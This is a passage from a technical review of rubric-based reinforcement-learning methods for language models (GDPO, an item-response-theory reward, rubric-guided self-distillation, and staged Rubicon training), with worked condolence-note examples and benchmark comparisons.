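CriPO keeps the combined reward and corrects some of its effects. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the training program combines the scores, because GRPO gives the same advantages to groups of responses that differ in important ways. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes/no rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the advantages are −1 and +1. If the other earns both, the advantages are still −1 and +1, although the gap between the responses is twice as large.

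GDPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_{1k}, \dots, r_{Gk})}{\text{std}(r_{1k}, \dots, r_{Gk})}$$

It then rescales the results across the whole batch, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. With two rewards of equal weight, a response that earns both now gets twice the advantage of a response that earns one.

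Note 4 would still get a negative advantage under GDPO, because the two criteria it misses outweigh the one it meets. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its advantage before rescaling is −0.69, and the other three notes get +0.23 each. GDPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the negative value applies to all of note 4.

The result can be different when few notes meet a criterion, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that criterion's effect. Suppose the policy writes 16 notes, all under 80 words. Twelve name the loss, one offers specific help without naming the loss, and three do neither. GRPO gives the helpful note an advantage of about −0.5, whereas GDPO gives it about +0.3. But GDPO would give the same boost to a note that offered no specific help if the judge misread its "let me know if you need anything" as a specific offer and made that mistake in only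 one of the 16 notes.

Liu and colleagues also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the policy often maximises the easy one whatever the weights. They solve this by making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. In the condolence rubric, a note could earn credit for staying under 80 words only if it names the loss, so a blank reply would earn nothing. This is a sensible approach when the developer knows which criterion should come first.

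The GDPO experiments covered tool use, mathematics and code, with at most three rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. On AIME problems, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's. The rewards in these experiments are much less ambiguous than a judge's opinion of a condolence note. *APE* (2026), a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, is somewhat closer to rubric scoring. It uses GDPO when a model that can read images scores several test points.

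### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Another approach gives more weight to criteria that distinguish between the current responses. POW3R and DIVA do this by adjusting the weights in the sum. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with Rubric Response Theory, a method that borrows from the statistics of exams. Two students with the same number of correct answers may not be equally able, because some questions are harder or reveal more about ability than others.

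The method treats each response as having a single hidden quality, $z$. The probability that the response meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j = \Phi\bigl(a_j(z - b_j)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the training program updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits the response's full set of verdicts, together with an assumption that extreme qualities are unlikely.

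Two notes that earn the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. Meeting a criterion that few notes meet is strong evidence of high quality, and missing one that nearly every note meets is strong evidence of low quality. If almost every note names the loss, leaving it out could lower note 4's reward even more than it does under a weighted sum.

The method is a poor fit for criteria that truly conflict because it uses a single hidden quality, which assumes that a better response is more likely to meet every criterion. That assumption is reasonable when the criteria are facts that a medical answer should contain, but less reasonable when a rubric requires both a specific offer and extreme brevity, since a writer who does better on one may do worse on the other. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a later version could use several hidden qualities for rubrics with explicit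 trade-offs.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets, and 0.8 points more than POW3R. The gain didn't appear with the other two models tested, where the method scored 0.2 points below GRPO (Qwen3.5-2B) and 0.1 points above it (Llama-3.1-8B). Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain is tentative. DIVA, which weights criteria by how much their scores vary, had a lower weighted score than GRPO with Qwen3.5-4B. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, giving more weight to criteria with varied scores also made the result worse.

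The method may be more useful for reducing judging and response length than for improving quality. It can predict which criteria will be most informative about the current responses and send only those to the judge. Judging half the criteria kept the average score within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging and shortened each training step by 24% to 29% on two of the datasets. The method also produced shorter responses than GRPO for every dataset and model, which is encouraging given so many cases of padding.

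### Training without a combined score

Combining three separate judgements into one number causes the conflict in the condolence example. A method without a reward avoids that step. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between a model's scores with and without the rubric in view, which Mahmoud and colleagues also measured. On medical prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33 without the rubric and 78 with it.

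One method keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and shows it the rubric. The policy, which sees only the user's prompt, writes a single response. At each token, the frozen copy reads the response so far and gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the policy's probabilities towards them. Training uses no judge scores and no comparisons between responses.

Suppose the policy begins a condolence note with "I was so sorry to hear". The frozen copy would probably favour a continuation that mentions Margaret's death. Later, after "I'd like to", it would favour a specific offer of help. The policy can learn from both corrections, and failing to mention the death doesn't reverse what it learns about offering help.

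Criteria can still conflict under this method. If the rubric asks for a specific offer and fewer than 80 words, the frozen copy has to balance the two as it predicts each token. The developer can't set that balance precisely, because the method has no formula that gives each criterion a weight.

Across four models, the method improved medical scores by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO, and science scores by 4.9 points, compared with 4.5. Rezaei and colleagues reasonably treat this as a tie. The method's main benefit is efficiency, since GRPO needed about a million judge calls for the medical prompts alone. But GRPO's judge was gpt-4o-mini, which is easy to game, and with a stronger judge GRPO scored higher than the method in some settings.

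Xia and colleagues got much worse results from a similar method. When they trained Qwen3-4B only to match the predictions it made when it could see the full rubric, its average score fell from 64.2 to 60.1. The two projects used different training data and different measures of the gap between predictions. Rezaei and colleagues also excluded the model's private reasoning from training, because the frozen copy's reasoning may refer to a rubric that the policy can't see. This improved their results for reasoning models by 2 to 4 points. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, so the method will probably need some tuning.

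### Conflicts between types of rubric

Criteria can also conflict when they belong to different prompts. GRPO never compares a story with an answer to a formatting request, but training on both kinds of prompt updates the same model, and an update that helps with one may harm the other.

While developing Rubicon, Huang and colleagues found that training on one type of rubric can lower scores on another, which they call the seesaw effect. They trained one model only on creativity and empathy rubrics and another only on instruction-following rubrics. The creative model's scores fell by 6.0 points on Collie, which tests writing under strict constraints, and by 5.9 on IFEval. The instruction-following model lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence.

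These runs show that a model can get worse at skills its training leaves out, but not what happens when it trains on both kinds of rubric together. Huang and colleagues say that joint training often reduced overall performance, but give no figures.

They responded by training in two stages. The first stage covered instruction following, using program checks and fixed rubrics. The second added creative, social and other open-ended tasks, using reference answers and criteria written for each prompt. Before and between the stages, they scored the base model's responses and dropped the prompts on which it did very well or very badly, since such prompts teach it little or may be faulty. They present the schedule as a practical measure and don't claim that it solves the problem.

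| Test | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 |
| Judgemark v2 | 56.20 | 69.20 |
| EQ-Bench3 | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| IFEval | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| Collie | 35.77 | 40.27 |
| IFScale | 54.68 | 60.79 |
| Average | 65.29 | 70.50 |

The staged model avoided most of the damage. It gained 4.5 points on Collie, where the creative model had lost 6.0, and lost only 1.85 on IFEval. However, more than a third of the average gain comes from Judgemark, which measures how well a model judges writing. The improvement may also come from including both kinds of task, whatever their order. To test this, the developers would need to train another model on the same prompts mixed together.

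Huang and colleagues also claim that Rubicon preserves general ability, but their results only partly support this. Scores rose on all six general tests, which cover knowledge, common sense and social reasoning. Results on the separate reasoning tests were mixed.

| Test | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.50 | 81.67 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.00 | 70.83 |
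| Math500 (mathematics) | 94.75 | 94.55 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 63.00 | 60.35 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 63.77 | 59.43 |
| Average | 73.80 | 73.37 |

The average hardly moved because the gains in mathematics offset the losses in science and code. In the text, Huang and colleagues highlight the gain of 4.17 points on AIME 2024 but don't discuss the slightly larger fall on LiveCodeBench. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain is little more than one extra correct answer. Some of the losses could be noise too, but a developer who wants one model for both stories and code should test for them. Adding coding tasks with verifiable rewards might prevent the loss, although Huang and colleagues leave open how the seesaw effect would behave in such a run.
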